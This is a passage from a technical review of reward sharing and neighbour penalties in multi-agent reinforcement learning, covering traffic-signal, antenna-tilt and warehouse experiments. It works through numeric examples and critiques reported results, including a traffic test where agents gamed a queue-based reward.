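Sharing therefore leaves the total reward unchanged. An agent that gives reward to its neighbours keeps less of its own, so it also gains less from harming them. Suppose A keeps all of its reward and B gives half of its reward to A. Releasing gives A 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 and holding gives it 2, so A releases. If A also gives away half of its own reward, releasing gives it 3 − 3.6 = −0.6 and holding gives it 1, so A holds.

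Conserving the total reward does not by itself produce cooperation, because the total is also conserved when every agent keeps its whole reward and acts selfishly.

The constraint also rules out some objectives. On a ring, agents can value both neighbours as much as themselves if each splits its reward into thirds. On the line from A to B to C, the only way to do this is for A and C to give everything to B and receive nothing, which leaves them with no reward to learn from. If each agent on the line instead splits its reward equally among itself and its neighbours, A still holds in the example. A keeps half of its own reward and receives a third of B's, so releasing is worth 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 and holding is worth 1. But A receives no part of C's loss, because agents share only with immediate neighbours and don't pass on what they receive.

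Weights can follow other rules. *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (2021) sets both weights with a single angle φ, using cos φ for an agent's own reward and sin φ for its neighbourhood's. At 0° only the agent's own reward counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the neighbourhood's counts. Negative angles reward the agent for lowering its neighbours' rewards. The two weights sum to about 1.41 at 45°, so this rule does not conserve the total.

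### How LToS learns the shares

Each agent has a high-level policy that chooses its outgoing shares and a low-level policy that chooses its actions. One round of training works as follows.

1. Neighbours exchange observations, and each agent's high-level policy chooses its shares.
2. Neighbours tell one another the shares. Each low-level policy picks an action based on the agent's observation and the shares it is about to receive.
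3. The agents act, exchange their local rewards, and compute their shaped rewards.
4. At intervals, each agent updates the Q-values of its low-level policy to fit the shaped reward.
5. Each agent calculates how its Q-value would change if each incoming share were slightly larger, and sends this number to the neighbour that chose the share. The neighbour adjusts its high-level policy to raise the combined value.

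Moving reward from one agent to another leaves the total unchanged, so step 5 can improve the total only if the shares change what agents do. In the traffic tests, the high-level policy chose new shares every 15 steps, or 150 seconds, so that the low-level policies had time to act on them.

Yi and colleagues prove that, when the low-level policies are fixed, the sum of the agents' shaped returns is the correct measure of the high-level policies' success. They also show that agents can approximate joint learning of the high-level policies by learning them separately. They do not prove that alternating between the two levels reaches the best joint behaviour. The low-level policies take the shares as an input, so neighbours must keep exchanging them after training.

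### What LToS achieved

In the corridor version of the prisoner's dilemma, LToS quickly reached the best possible average. One agent began by giving its whole reward to the other, which removed the incentive to race for the middle goal. However, training started with each agent keeping half of its reward, and with two agents that split already makes both maximise the average. Agents with shares fixed at one half also came to cooperate, but more slowly.

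In the "jungle" game, 20 agents look for 12 pieces of food. An agent earns a reward of 1 for eating and 2 for attacking another agent, and the victim loses 4. Each agent's neighbours are the three agents nearest to it. The traffic tests used a 6 × 6 grid and a network of 33 real junctions in Shenzhen. Each junction's local reward was minus its total queue. The table gives average reward per step in the jungle and, for traffic, the average number of red lights a vehicle waits for at each junction.

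| Method | Jungle (higher is better) | 6 × 6 grid (lower is better) | Shenzhen (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 0.24 | 0.90 | 13.99 |
| LToS's low-level learner, no sharing | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.02 |
| Fixed shares | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| LToS | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| NeurComm | −0.05 | 0.71 | 2.27 |
| ConseNet | −0.04 | 0.78 | 7.63 |
| Intention Propagation (agents share their plans) | 0.63 | 4.67 | 5.52 |
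| LIO (agents learn to pay one another) | 0.00 | 7.74 | 19.15 |
| QMIX | 0.04 | 5.94 | 19.74 |
| Rough limit | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The most informative comparison is with fixed shares, because only the high-level learning differs. Fixed shares barely improved on no sharing, and the rewards in the jungle help to explain why. Each agent kept half of its reward and gave a sixth to each neighbour. An attack on a neighbour was worth 1 − 4/6 = 0.33 to the attacker, so attacking was still worthwhile whenever no food was in reach. Agents would have had to keep less than 40% to remove that incentive. On the traffic grid, each junction kept 80%, so a junction with four neighbours gave each of them 5%. Yi and colleagues chose these fixed shares by searching for the best ones.

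With learned shares, most junctions kept less of their reward during the two rush hours, and least in the heavier one. A fixed weight cannot vary this way, and this variation could plausibly account for much of the gain.

The comparison with NeurComm is weaker because Yi and colleagues ran NeurComm on traffic with a spatial discount factor of 0.1, to match the starting shares of LToS, although it had worked best at 1 in Chu and colleagues' traffic tests. LToS also still needs some hand-tuning, because the designer sets the share that agents keep at the start, which ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 across the tasks.

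### A central tax planner

LOPT, the method of Hua and colleagues, hands the weights to a central program called the tax planner. At every step, the planner observes the global state, all actions and all rewards, and sets a tax rate θ_i and an allowance rate δ_i for each agent. The agent's reward changes by

F_i = −θ_i r_i + δ_i × (sum over all agents j of θ_j r_j)

Each agent pays a percentage of its own reward into a common pot and receives a percentage of the pot. The planner is also a reinforcement learning agent, and its reward is the sum of all local rewards. A penalty discourages it from paying out more or less than it collects.

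The target is the Pigouvian charge described earlier, which equals the loss of social welfare:

E_i = Q*(s, a*) − Q(s, a_i with the others' best actions)

As printed, the paper adds this quantity to the agent's reward, so agents would gain by doing harm. Its proof requires the opposite sign. The definition also can't produce an allowance, because E_i is never negative when no departure from the best joint action can raise welfare. The allowances that LOPT learns must therefore come from the planner's search for higher total reward.

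Hua and colleagues prove two theorems. The first is that suitable tax rates always exist, provided that each agent treats the others as part of its environment and that taxed agents have a non-zero reward. This is close to saying that any amount can be written as a percentage of any non-zero amount. In the three-junction example, charging A 8 on its gain of 6 from releasing is a tax of 133%. The planner's network can only output rates up to 100%, but that is enough here, because any tax above 67% on releasing leaves A with less than the 2 it gets, untaxed, for holding.

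According to the second theorem, a planner that maximises social welfare sets taxes "qualitatively equivalent" to the optimal ones. The proof shows only that each agent comes to prefer its part of the best joint action. Every tax on A between 67% and 100% meets that condition, so the learned tax need not measure the externality, although the paper presents it as a way to quantify one. The theorem also does not account for interactions between agents or show that training will find the best planner.

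The experiments used Escape Room and Clean Up. In this version of Escape Room, the agent that opens the door earns 10, and each agent that pulls the lever loses 1. The best total is 9 with two agents and 8 with three, two of whom must pull. LOPT quickly reached the optimum in both versions and solved each in a single step. Selfish learners failed completely, while LIO came close to the optimum but fluctuated as agents went back to waiting for others to pull.

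In Clean Up, several other methods came close to the best result with two agents on the smallest map, but LOPT's advantage was clearer on larger maps. In a recorded game with five agents, one cleaned full-time, two divided their time between cleaning and harvesting, and two only harvested. The planner taxed the harvesters heavily and added to the cleaner's reward.

The largest test used five agents, and the planner's task grows with the network. For 100 junctions, it would have to set 200 rates at every step from the state of the whole city. Hua and colleagues name a decentralised version as future work. A central planner may not be necessary, since the agents in *D3C* (2020) learn how far to mix their rewards with those of others. Each agent is guided by an estimate of how much welfare the group loses through selfishness. The method improved results for the group and for each agent in several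 dilemmas, including a road network where adding a road slows everyone down.

### Learning who should adjust

A weight combines two choices, how strong the total penalty should be and who should bear it. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, separate them for agents that share a limit on some cost c. Agent i trains on

r̃_i = r_i − N × λ × ρ_i × c

where N is the number of agents. The strength λ rises while the total cost is over its limit and falls while it is under. The shares ρ_i sum to 1. To choose them, the algorithm copies the agents, trains the copies briefly under the current shares, estimates which change in the shares would raise the total reward, and discards the copies.

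In one task, three buildings tried to keep temperatures comfortable while limiting their combined electricity use. Learned shares raised the total comfort score from −16,870 to −14,510 and left excess electricity use almost unchanged. In an episode that Cao and colleagues examined closely, two buildings were too cold and had shares of about 0.39 each, while the third, which tended to be too warm, had 0.22. Cutting the cooling made the cold buildings more comfortable and saved electricity, so they were the easiest to adjust.

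The improvement is still uncertain. It is averaged over three training runs, and scores under equal shares varied by about 3,000 between runs. Three of six nearby settings for the algorithm that learns the shares did worse than equal shares. However, the method had the highest average total reward in all four tasks tested, one of which had 400 agents.

### Learned shaping without a view of the team

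Akella (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. In the tested method, each agent had its own network that added a learned reward based only on that agent's observations. Akella compared this method with IPPO, in which agents learn independently, and MAPPO, in which a central value estimate uses the whole state during training.

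| Method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned shaping, decentralised | −24.20 | 0.888 |
| IPPO | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.273 |

Akella proposes three causes. Agents that learn at the same time keep changing one another's environment. The number of joint actions an agent must consider to work out its own contribution grows exponentially. And a reward based on local information can lead an agent away from the team's goal.

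All three difficulties are real, but the experiment does not show that they caused the result. Two other agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, while the formula in the paper gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million. The learned reward made no significant difference, and IPPO did about as badly without it, so the large gap is between central and independent training.

The scores are also hard to interpret. The stated reward subtracts distances and collisions, so it can't be positive, yet MAPPO averages 1.92. Bonuses used in training could explain a positive score, but MAPPO covered the fewest landmarks and so would have earned the least from the landmark bonus. As written, the distance formula measures how far each agent is from its nearest landmark. Apart from collision penalties, three agents near the same landmark therefore score as well as three that spread out. The reported effect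 size for the gap between MAPPO and learned shaping is 2.84, but the printed averages and spreads imply more than 40. Each method had only three training runs, and MAPPO had a higher learning rate and more updates per batch.

Other tests of the same task did not find a gap this large. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) reports −132.46 for IPPO and −128.64 for MAPPO, a difference of 3%. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) used ten training runs per method on three tasks of this kind and found IPPO slightly behind on the other two tasks.

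Even if the numbers were sound, one task with three agents could not establish a fundamental limit, and Akella acknowledges that other tasks, team sizes and designs might give different results. The learned reward also received no information about how the other agents were doing, and the paper describes no training signal tying it to the team's score. LToS has both because neighbours exchange rewards and Q-value changes, and it learns useful shares without a central planner.

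## Tests against purely local rewards and against neighbour-aware value estimates

A clean test of the neighbour term would train two sets of agents that differ only in their rewards. The comparison of fixed reward shares with no sharing in the LToS experiments came close to this, and the fixed shares made little difference. Most papers change the agents' observations or networks along with the reward. Other methods leave each agent's reward unchanged and include neighbours in the estimates of how good its actions were, so cooperation may not require a new reward.

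### Antenna tilt with and without neighbouring cells

Tilting a radio antenna can improve the signal in its own cell and worsen it in the cells around it. Mendo, Outes-Carnero and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization*, trained one agent per cell to adjust this tilt. At each step an agent keeps the tilt or changes it by one degree up or down. The agents' measure of performance is

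M(t) = 1 + 0.5 × [G(t) + G_nb(t) − C(t) − C_nb(t)]

G is the share of the cell's traffic with good coverage and good signal quality, and C is its congestion rate. G_nb and C_nb are averages over the closest cells, with more weight on cells whose coverage overlaps more with the agent's own. The reward is the relative change from one step to the next:

r(t+1) = 1000 × [M(t+1) − M(t)] / M(t)

Suppose a cell has no congestion and 60% good traffic, and its neighbours average 70% good traffic. Changing the tilt raises the cell's good traffic to 66% but lowers the neighbours' average to 62%. M falls from 1.65 to 1.64, so the agent receives a reward of about −6. If the reward counted only the agent's own cell, the change would earn a positive reward.

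This reward is a two-sided comparison with the previous step, the kind that gave junction A back 90% of its penalty at γ = 0.9. Mendo and colleagues set γ to 0, so a later recovery does not offset any of the loss. This works because a new tilt takes effect immediately in their simulator. The reward still includes the effects of other cells that change their tilt in the same step.

The simulator places users at random and computes the signal each one receives. Training ran for 500 episodes of 20 steps on a network of 57 cells, 21 of them adjustable. Testing ran for 300 episodes on a network of 273 cells, 183 of them adjustable, with different antenna heights, distances, frequencies and amounts of traffic. The table shows the average improvement by the end of an episode.

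| Measure | Expert rules | Agents with own cell only | Agents with neighbouring cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good traffic | 16.3% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| Good coverage | 13.3% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Good signal quality | 14.0% | 24.8% | 27.4% |

Including the neighbours raised the gain in good traffic by 4 percentage points, or about 14%. The paper's text gives the difference as 70%, but this is probably a mistake, because that figure matches how far the own-cell agents outperformed the expert rules. Both kinds of agent removed all congestion, taking an average of 3.1 and 3.0 steps.

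The experiment can't show how much of the 4 points came from the reward, because the other agents could also see neighbour information, such as congestion in the surrounding cells, that was missing from the own-cell agents' state. Separating the two effects would require testing agents that see neighbouring cells but are rewarded only for their own, and agents that are rewarded for neighbouring cells but see only their own. The paper also reports no repeated training runs, so the 300 episodes show how results vary between networks, but not how they would vary if the agents were retrained.

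Bouton, Farooq and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mobile Networks*, had already approached the same problem with local rewards. Their method estimates a value for each linked pair of cells based on both cells' tilts. Each cell divides its reward equally among its links, so the estimate for cells i and j learns from r_i/n_i + r_j/n_j, where n is a cell's number of neighbours. Over all links, these shares sum to the total reward. The cells then exchange messages to find tilts with a high combined value. Bouton and colleagues report that, with more than 200 antennas, this outperformed other multi-agent methods. However, the cells must exchange messages at every decision, while a neighbour term needs data from neighbours only during training. Mendo and colleagues did not use the method as a baseline.

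### Adding advantages instead of rewards

A policy-gradient method makes an action more or less likely in proportion to its estimated advantage. Suppose agent i trains on its neighbours' rewards as well as its own, with fixed weights:

r̃_i = r_i + Σ_j w_ij r_j

Expected returns add up in the same way as rewards, provided that all of them use the same γ and the same policies. Therefore

Q̃_i = Q_i + Σ_j w_ij Q_j and Ṽ_i = V_i + Σ_j w_ij V_j

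Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

Adv̂_i = Adv_i + Σ_j w_ij Adv_j

where Adv̂_i is the advantage under the shaped reward and Adv_j is the effect of the action on agent j's return, compared with what j could expect beforehand. If the value estimates are exact, adding the neighbours' advantages therefore gives the same expected policy gradient as adding their rewards.

The table shows this for the three junctions, with γ = 0.9, weights of 1 and a policy under which A releases its traffic half the time.

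| Advantage for | A releases | A holds |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −2 |
| B | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| C | −1.62 | +1.62 |
| Sum | −3.22 | +3.22 |

With a shaped reward, A's return is −4.44 if it releases and 2 if it holds. The average is −1.22, so the advantages are again −3.22 and +3.22.

The equivalence can hold even when the value estimates are inexact. If the agent uses the weighted sum of the separate estimates as its own estimate, the weighted sum of the agents' temporal-difference errors exactly equals the temporal-difference error for the shaped reward. But an agent with a shaped reward normally trains a single estimate of the combined return, and this estimate is inaccurate in different ways. For example, A's network might not receive data from B's side streets as input, while B's own network does.

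Such mistakes matter less when the method looks further ahead before relying on an estimate. In the earlier example where B's estimate missed the approaching cars, B's error was 0 at time 0 and −8 at time 1. A method that uses only the error at time 0 would not penalise A. Generalised advantage estimation adds later errors, multiplied by γλ for each step of delay, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.95, A's penalty for the harm to B is 0.9 × 0.95 × 8 = 6.84. With λ = 1, the penalty is the full 7.2. The estimate then affects only the noise in the gradient, as long as it does not depend on A's own action.

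Two common practices break the equivalence. The first is rescaling each agent's advantages to the same spread before adding them, as some implementations do. If B's advantages vary ten times as much as A's, this turns a weight of 1 on B into a weight of 0.1. The second is Q-learning, which assumes the best next action for whichever reward it learns from. The best action for B's reward may differ from the best action for the combined reward.

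### How many neighbours to include

*Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* examines how many agents' rewards should enter agent i's advantage. It concludes that the most accurate choice is to include exactly the agents that i affects. Omitting any of their rewards biases the gradient, and including other agents' rewards adds noise but no information.

Its proof does not quite establish this, because including an affected neighbour also adds noise. Suppose A's choice changes a neighbour's return by only 0.1 cars, while other factors make that return vary with a standard deviation of 5 cars. After m tries of each action, including the neighbour removes a squared bias of 0.01 but adds a variance of 50/m, so it improves accuracy only after 5,000 tries of each action.

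In the paper's one-way ring game, each of 20 agents could benefit itself at the expense of the next two. Agents trained only on their own advantages reached a total return of −159. Adding the advantages of neighbours one link away raised it to +158, even though the harm extended two links. These results barely varied over five training runs. In three other games, where agents bore at least part of the harm they caused, the best range was 0 or 1 links and the differences were small.

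A larger test used a simulated Manhattan grid of 196 traffic signals. Each signal's reward combined average speed, queue length, waiting time and "pressure", the difference between incoming and outgoing traffic. The test varied only the range over which advantages were summed. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three training runs.

| Rewards included | Total return | Average queue | Average wait (seconds) |
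|---|---|---|---|
| Own junction | 1,652.8 ± 4.5 | 6.77 ± 0.04 | 298 ± 47 |
| Up to one link away | 1,663.7 ± 7.5 | 6.68 ± 0.21 | 276 ± 58 |
| Up to two links away | 1,663.8 ± 6.0 | 6.50 ± 0.06 | 259 ± 45 |
| All 196 junctions | 1,068.1 ± 7.5 | 15.62 ± 0.23 | 969 ± 49 |

Adding neighbours' rewards increased the total return by less than 1%. According to the paper, the three local versions differ by no more than the variation between runs. That is fair for returns and waiting times, but the average queue with a range of two links is 4% shorter than with no neighbours, which is more than the variation shown. In new runs of the first two settings, made for another comparison, the gap in total return between them was 3.0, down from 10.9.

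The paper's explanation is that a junction's own queue already reflects most of the effects of its actions. The choice of pressure as the reward may also contribute, because pressure usually compares vehicles on incoming roads with vehicles on outgoing roads, which lead to the neighbours. If the test used this definition, even the agents with "own junction" rewards had some incentive not to send cars into a full road.

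Summing all 196 rewards failed, and the total return hardly rose during training. In the 2020 traffic experiments, which had at most 28 junctions, several kinds of agent had done best with the undiscounted sum. Network size could plausibly explain the difference, although the training methods also differed.

Methods can also account for neighbours in the "ratio" of the paper's title. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind IPPO and MAPPO, reuses each batch of experience several times. It weights an action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and limits how far this ratio can move the policy. Some methods multiply the ratios of several agents. The paper proves that, at the start of an update, a different weighting of the advantages gives the same expected gradient as multiplying the ratios. As the policies change, the noise grows much faster with multiplied ratios.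 If each ratio has a variance of 0.01, the product has a variance of about 0.05 for five agents and about 6 for 196. In the Manhattan test, multiplying all 196 ratios failed as badly as summing all the rewards.

### Leaving out only what an agent cannot affect

Le and Ta prove that their filter, which leaves out rewards an agent cannot yet affect, does not change the agent's objective. Agent j's policy gradient needs agent i's rewards only from the first meeting time T_ji onwards, so the relevant sum is

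sum over all agents i, and all steps k ≥ T_ji, of γ^k r_i(k)

For junction A, this includes its own rewards from time 0, B's from time 1 and C's from time 2.

In their theorem, the filter reduces the number of samples needed for N agents from a multiple of N² to the same multiple of the sum of γ^T over all pairs of agents. On a 5 × 5 grid where effects move one link per step, this saves 27% of the samples at γ = 0.9 but only 3% at γ = 0.99. The filter is more useful where agents rarely meet.

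The foraging tests are of this kind. Agents move around a grid and collect food, some of which requires several agents. The filter improved independent learners, as reported earlier, and also raised the average score of MAPPO agents to 0.85, compared with 0.58 for local rewards and 0.77 for the global reward. In three ordinary scenarios, local rewards worked better than the global reward. In three others, at least two agents had to cooperate but only the highest-level one received a reward. Agents with local rewards failed to learn in two of those three, while the filtered version was competitive in all six scenarios.

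Le and Ta's agents had to learn who affects whom. The method links agent j to agent i if the change in i's state helps predict j's action. In foraging, the learned links worked almost as well as a hand-written rule based on distance. Since the links can be wrong, the method keeps 5% of the weight on errors it would otherwise filter out. In the combat game where the filter did not help, QMIX performed consistently well. Le and Ta warn that their method can miss effects that depend on another agent's state rather than its action.

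In *GRA* (graph-based reward aggregation), Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start from known links instead. Their "learning graph" connects agent i to every agent whose reward its policy can eventually affect. They build it from three simpler graphs, which record who observes whom, whose state affects whose, and whose reward depends on whom. They compute agent i's advantage from the sum of the rewards of the agents it is connected to, and prove that a change in i's policy changes this sum by exactly as much as it changes the global total.

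On the line of three junctions, A would count all three rewards, B would count its own and C's, and C would count only its own. But if traffic flows both ways, every junction can eventually affect every other. The learning graph is then complete, so each junction uses the global reward. Tang and colleagues assume the graph is not complete, which suits one-way supply chains better than most road networks.

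Their tests included networks of 9 and 20 warehouses that send stock to one another, a task in which 20 agents surround a target, and two inventory systems in which warehouses order from suppliers. GRA learned better policies than the baselines in the warehouse networks and was among the best methods in the target task. The table shows the percentage of final demand that each method met in the inventory systems. MADDPG gives each agent a value estimate based on all agents' observations and actions, and REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method, here trained on the global reward.

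| Method | Four warehouses in a row | Branching network |
|---|---|---|
| GRA | 79.17% | 83.15% |
| MAPPO | 63.11% | 58.61% |
| MADDPG | 37.53% | 43.17% |
| REINFORCE | 31.70% | 44.50% |

These differences are large, but Tang and colleagues do not state how many training runs they used. They also did not test independent learners with purely local rewards. The results therefore support leaving out irrelevant rewards, but do not show how much an agent gains by counting its neighbours' rewards.

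### Giving the value estimate more information

A neighbour-aware value estimate can also leave the agent's objective unchanged. In Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *CoordLight*, each traffic signal's estimate takes its neighbours' states and current actions as inputs, and learns how much attention to give each neighbour. The advantage still uses only the agent's own reward:

Adv_i = r_i + γ V_i(next step, with neighbours' next actions) − V_i(now, with neighbours' current actions)

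If B's side street sends a column of cars to A, A's estimate can now account for it, so training attributes less of the resulting congestion to A's own action. This reduces noise in A's training but gives A no new incentive to avoid harming B. The agents in the corridor game also had information about each other and still collided.

CoordLight's agents do have such a reason, because their reward is minus the queues on both incoming and outgoing roads. Each outgoing road is a neighbour's incoming road, so the reward already includes a neighbour term with a weight of 1 on the roads the junctions share. If all 8 of B's extra cars wait on the road from A, this term is enough to make A hold, even though A's reward does not include C's loss.

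Zhang and colleagues tested CoordLight on simulated networks of 12 junctions in Jinan, 16 in Hangzhou and 196 in New York. They trained a separate policy for each of seven traffic patterns and evaluated each policy in ten one-hour episodes. The table compares CoordLight's average travel times, in seconds, with those of three of the nine baselines. MaxPressure is a fixed rule that balances traffic between incoming and outgoing roads. DenseLight uses a different reward and information from further away, and SocialLight estimates each junction's contribution to its neighbourhood. The DenseLight figures come from its original paper.

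| Traffic pattern | MaxPressure | DenseLight | SocialLight | CoordLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 274 | 227 | 218 | 199 |
| Jinan 2 | 245 | 216 | 212 | 198 |
| Jinan 3 | 246 | 240 | 210 | 191 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 289 | 248 | 255 | 248 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 349 | 272 | 289 | 251 |
| New York 1 | 1,180 | 803 | 772 | 748 |
| New York 2 | 1,536 | – | 1,107 | 1,039 |

CoordLight had the shortest travel times in six of the seven patterns and tied with DenseLight in the other. Its lead over SocialLight ranged from 2.5% to 13%. Zhang and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁸ for all seven comparisons with SocialLight, but the tests appear to treat evaluation episodes as the samples. They show that the trained policies differ but don't establish that another training run would give the same result.

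SocialLight is an especially relevant baseline because its cooperative reward covers the whole neighbourhood. CoordLight beat it with a reward that covers only adjoining roads. But CoordLight also uses a more detailed description of traffic, which includes the vehicles about to join each queue. When Zhang and colleagues gave SocialLight the same description in New York, it improved notably, so part of CoordLight's lead probably comes from its better inputs. They also trained CoordLight with SocialLight's reward and found that it supported better coordination. The paper itself gives no figures for either experiment.

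The clearest evidence about the value estimate comes from the second Hangzhou pattern, where Zhang and colleagues removed parts of CoordLight one at a time and kept the reward the same. Training was slower and less stable when the value estimate left out neighbours' actions. Performance also fell when they removed either the detailed traffic description or the network that combines information from neighbours over time. Better estimates therefore helped agents learn from a reward that already encouraged cooperation. They did not test a reward without the outgoing queues, so the experiment does not show whether better estimates could replace that part of the reward.

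GRA adds neighbours' rewards to the advantage and also uses them as inputs to the value estimate. When Tang and colleagues removed these inputs, performance with 20 warehouses clearly fell. But using current rewards as inputs can bias the advantage, because they may already include the effect of the action being judged. In a single-step task, a perfect estimate that took the reward as an input would equal that reward, and every action would have an advantage of zero. The warehouse test avoids this problem because its rewards depend on stock levels before the agents act. In the inventory systems, an order can change the supplier's sales in the same step, so some bias is possible.

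### Simulated agents with a common designer

All the results in this section come from simulations, as do the pathfinding results for CoRS. RECON, which was tested on two real robots, is a rare exception. Mendo and colleagues trained and tested their agents in the same simulator, using regular layouts for both. Zhang and colleagues used the same four-way design for every junction and left accidents and road closures to future work.

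Zhang and colleagues tested faulty measurements by adding random errors to the measured position of the first moving vehicle, with standard deviations of 10, 20 and 30 metres. Average travel times rose by at most a little over 2%. Such errors are as likely to make a road look emptier as busier, whereas an operator who exaggerates congestion to keep traffic away makes it look busier.

In each test, one research team chose all the agents' rewards and learning rules. In the antenna, Manhattan, foraging and CoordLight experiments, the agents also shared one policy network, so what was learned at one junction or cell applied to all. Two neighbouring cities that bought their traffic systems from different suppliers would not have this advantage, and each could change its agents' rewards without telling the other.

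## How the penalty misfires and how it can be gamed

A neighbour term can fail even when every agent reports honestly, and it can fail in other ways when someone gains by distorting it. Researchers have observed a few of these failures in simulations, including weights set too high and traffic policies that exploited how their designers measured queues. Most of the others are deductions from the formulas.

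### Blame for harm that others caused

Most neighbour terms penalise an agent for a change at its neighbour, whatever caused it. Unrelated causes, such as rush-hour traffic, only add noise. But the penalty becomes biased if another agent's behaviour changes at the same time as the agent's own, which is likely when all agents are learning at once.

Suppose junctions A and D both feed B. A release by A adds 3 cars at B, a release by D adds 5, and C is unaffected. In the stored experience A learns from, A and D each released on 90% of steps in the first half and 10% in the second. D therefore released on 82% of the steps when A released and 18% of the steps when A held. As a result, A's estimate of the effect of its own release includes part of D's, and comes to 3 + 5 × (0.82 − 0.18) = 6.2 cars. With γ = 0.9 and a weight of 1, A values releasing at 6 − 0.9 × 6.2 = 0.42, although its true value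 to the junctions is 6 − 0.9 × 3 = 3.3. Holding is worth 2, so A learns to hold.

A counterfactual comparison removes this bias but requires a model of B's queue. Training only on recent experience takes less computation, but it reduces the bias without removing it.

Adding neighbours makes the cause of a loss harder to identify. Hostallero and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing an agent's peers for PED-DQN. If every other agent is a peer, any of them could have caused a reported loss, and averaging dilutes the report. If the group is too small, reports of harm that concerns everyone spread slowly or not at all.

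A loss of 8 cars at B alone averages 2 across four peers and 0.33 across the other 24 junctions of a 5 × 5 grid. If each junction's score varies by 5 cars, A would need about 13 tries of each action to detect the loss with four peers and 75 with 24. A weight above 12 would make the diluted penalty large enough to stop A from releasing, but it would multiply the noise by the same amount. Dilution may also partly explain why PED-DQN did worse on the ring with more distant peers.

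### Harm that arrives too late

A neighbour term penalises only harm that arrives within the period over which the agent adds up its rewards. With γ = 0, as for the antenna agents, that period is a single step. If A's cars needed several steps to reach B, γ = 0 would let A release them without penalty.

A higher γ gradually lengthens the period. At γ = 0.9, a loss of 8 cars at B counts as 4.25 if it arrives after six steps, just above the 4 that A gains by releasing. If it arrives after seven steps, it counts as 3.83 and A releases. At γ = 0.99, the same loss after seven steps counts as 7.46.

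Looking further ahead also adds noise. If B's score varies by 5 cars independently at each step, A needs about 3 tries of each action to detect a loss of 8 in a single step. If A adds up B's score over 20 steps, it needs about 63 tries to detect the same loss. Using B's value estimate can reduce how far ahead A has to look, if that estimate accounts for the approaching cars.

### When doing nothing becomes the safe choice

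If holding traffic is the default action, a counterfactual neighbour term is always zero when A holds. Any other action risks a penalty, and a heavier weight makes that penalty larger while holding remains unpenalised. With enough weight, A holds traffic even when its own drivers lose far more by waiting than B's would if A released them.

A penalty-only term can have this effect even when the agent does no harm on average. Suppose a release is equally likely to lengthen B's queue by 4 cars or shorten it by 4. A two-sided term averages zero at any weight. A penalty-only term leaves out the improvements, so it averages 2 per release before weighting. At a weight of 3, the average penalty is 6, which is more than the 4 that A gains, so A never releases.

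In experiments, excessive weights have caused losses through action as well as inaction. In the garden example of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the agent with a coefficient of 10 built a fence that cost more than the damage it prevented.

### Costs that move out of sight

The neighbour penalty counts only harm to the agents on its list, so an agent has an incentive to shift harm to agents outside the list if it can.

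Suppose A can also send its traffic down a side street that has no signal controller. A then gains 5, and B and C lose nothing, but 12 cars are stuck in the side street one step later. The table uses γ = 0.9 and the original losses of 8 at B and 4 at C.

| A's action | A's local reward | A's reward with full penalties for B and C | Total including the side street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 6 | −4.44 | −4.44 |
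| Hold | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Use the side street | 5 | 5 | −5.8 |

A releases its cars if there is no neighbour term. Adding an accurate penalty for every junction on the network makes A send them down the side street instead, and the total is lower than it would be without the penalty. This example is a deduction, but the mechanism requires only an unmonitored place to put the cars. The same thing can happen with pedestrians, because a count of waiting cars leaves them out. RECON penalises harm to bystanders, but its central process must be given the severity of each kind of harm in advance.

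### The blocked entry roads in Monaco

The clearest observed case of gaming comes from the 2020 traffic tests by Chu and colleagues. In the Monaco test, the agents with learned communication (NeurComm, CommNet and DIAL) earned the highest reward, which depended only on queues measured by detectors near the junctions. The ranking was very different on other measures of traffic.

| Monaco, 2020 | NeurComm | CommNet | DIAL | FPrint | ConseNet | Independent |
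|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue (cars) | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 2.74 | 1.93 |
| Delay at a junction (seconds per car) | 221 | 237 | 231 | 175 | 187 | 147 |
| Average speed (metres per second) | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 1.26 | 1.03 | 2.36 |
| Delay per trip (seconds) | 569 | 847 | 506 | 428 | 540 | 295 |

NeurComm had the shortest queues, but its cars moved at less than a quarter of the speed of those under independent learners, and trips were delayed for almost twice as long. Chu and colleagues explain that the communicating policies learned to block short entry roads. This reduced the number of cars on the network and lengthened queues only slightly. They did not rerun the test with blocking prevented, so it is unclear how much of the delay the blocking caused. On the 5 × 5 grid, however, NeurComm had both the shortest queues and the shortest delay at junctions, at 68 seconds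 compared with 376 for independent learners.

A neighbour term based on the same queues would not have caught this, and it can even create the incentive to block an entry road. Suppose the road has room for 6 cars and its signal stays red. The junction's queue grows by at most 6, because the detectors don't count cars still waiting to enter the network. Meanwhile, the junctions further in have 10 fewer cars in their queues. A junction that counted only its own queue would lose 6 by blocking the road, but one that also counted its neighbours' queues in full would gain 4.

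NeurComm had this kind of reward, because its agents counted the queues of all 28 junctions in full. The tests included no selfish agents, so they don't show whether selfish agents would have blocked fewer roads.

Including the cars outside the network in the penalty would remove the incentive to block in the example. If 20 cars were waiting to enter, blocking would add 26 to the penalty and subtract 10. To include these cars, the designer would need detectors further out or a count of planned trips. Checking results against a measure that the agents were not trained on, such as trip delay, can also reveal the problem, as it did here.

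### When a false report pays

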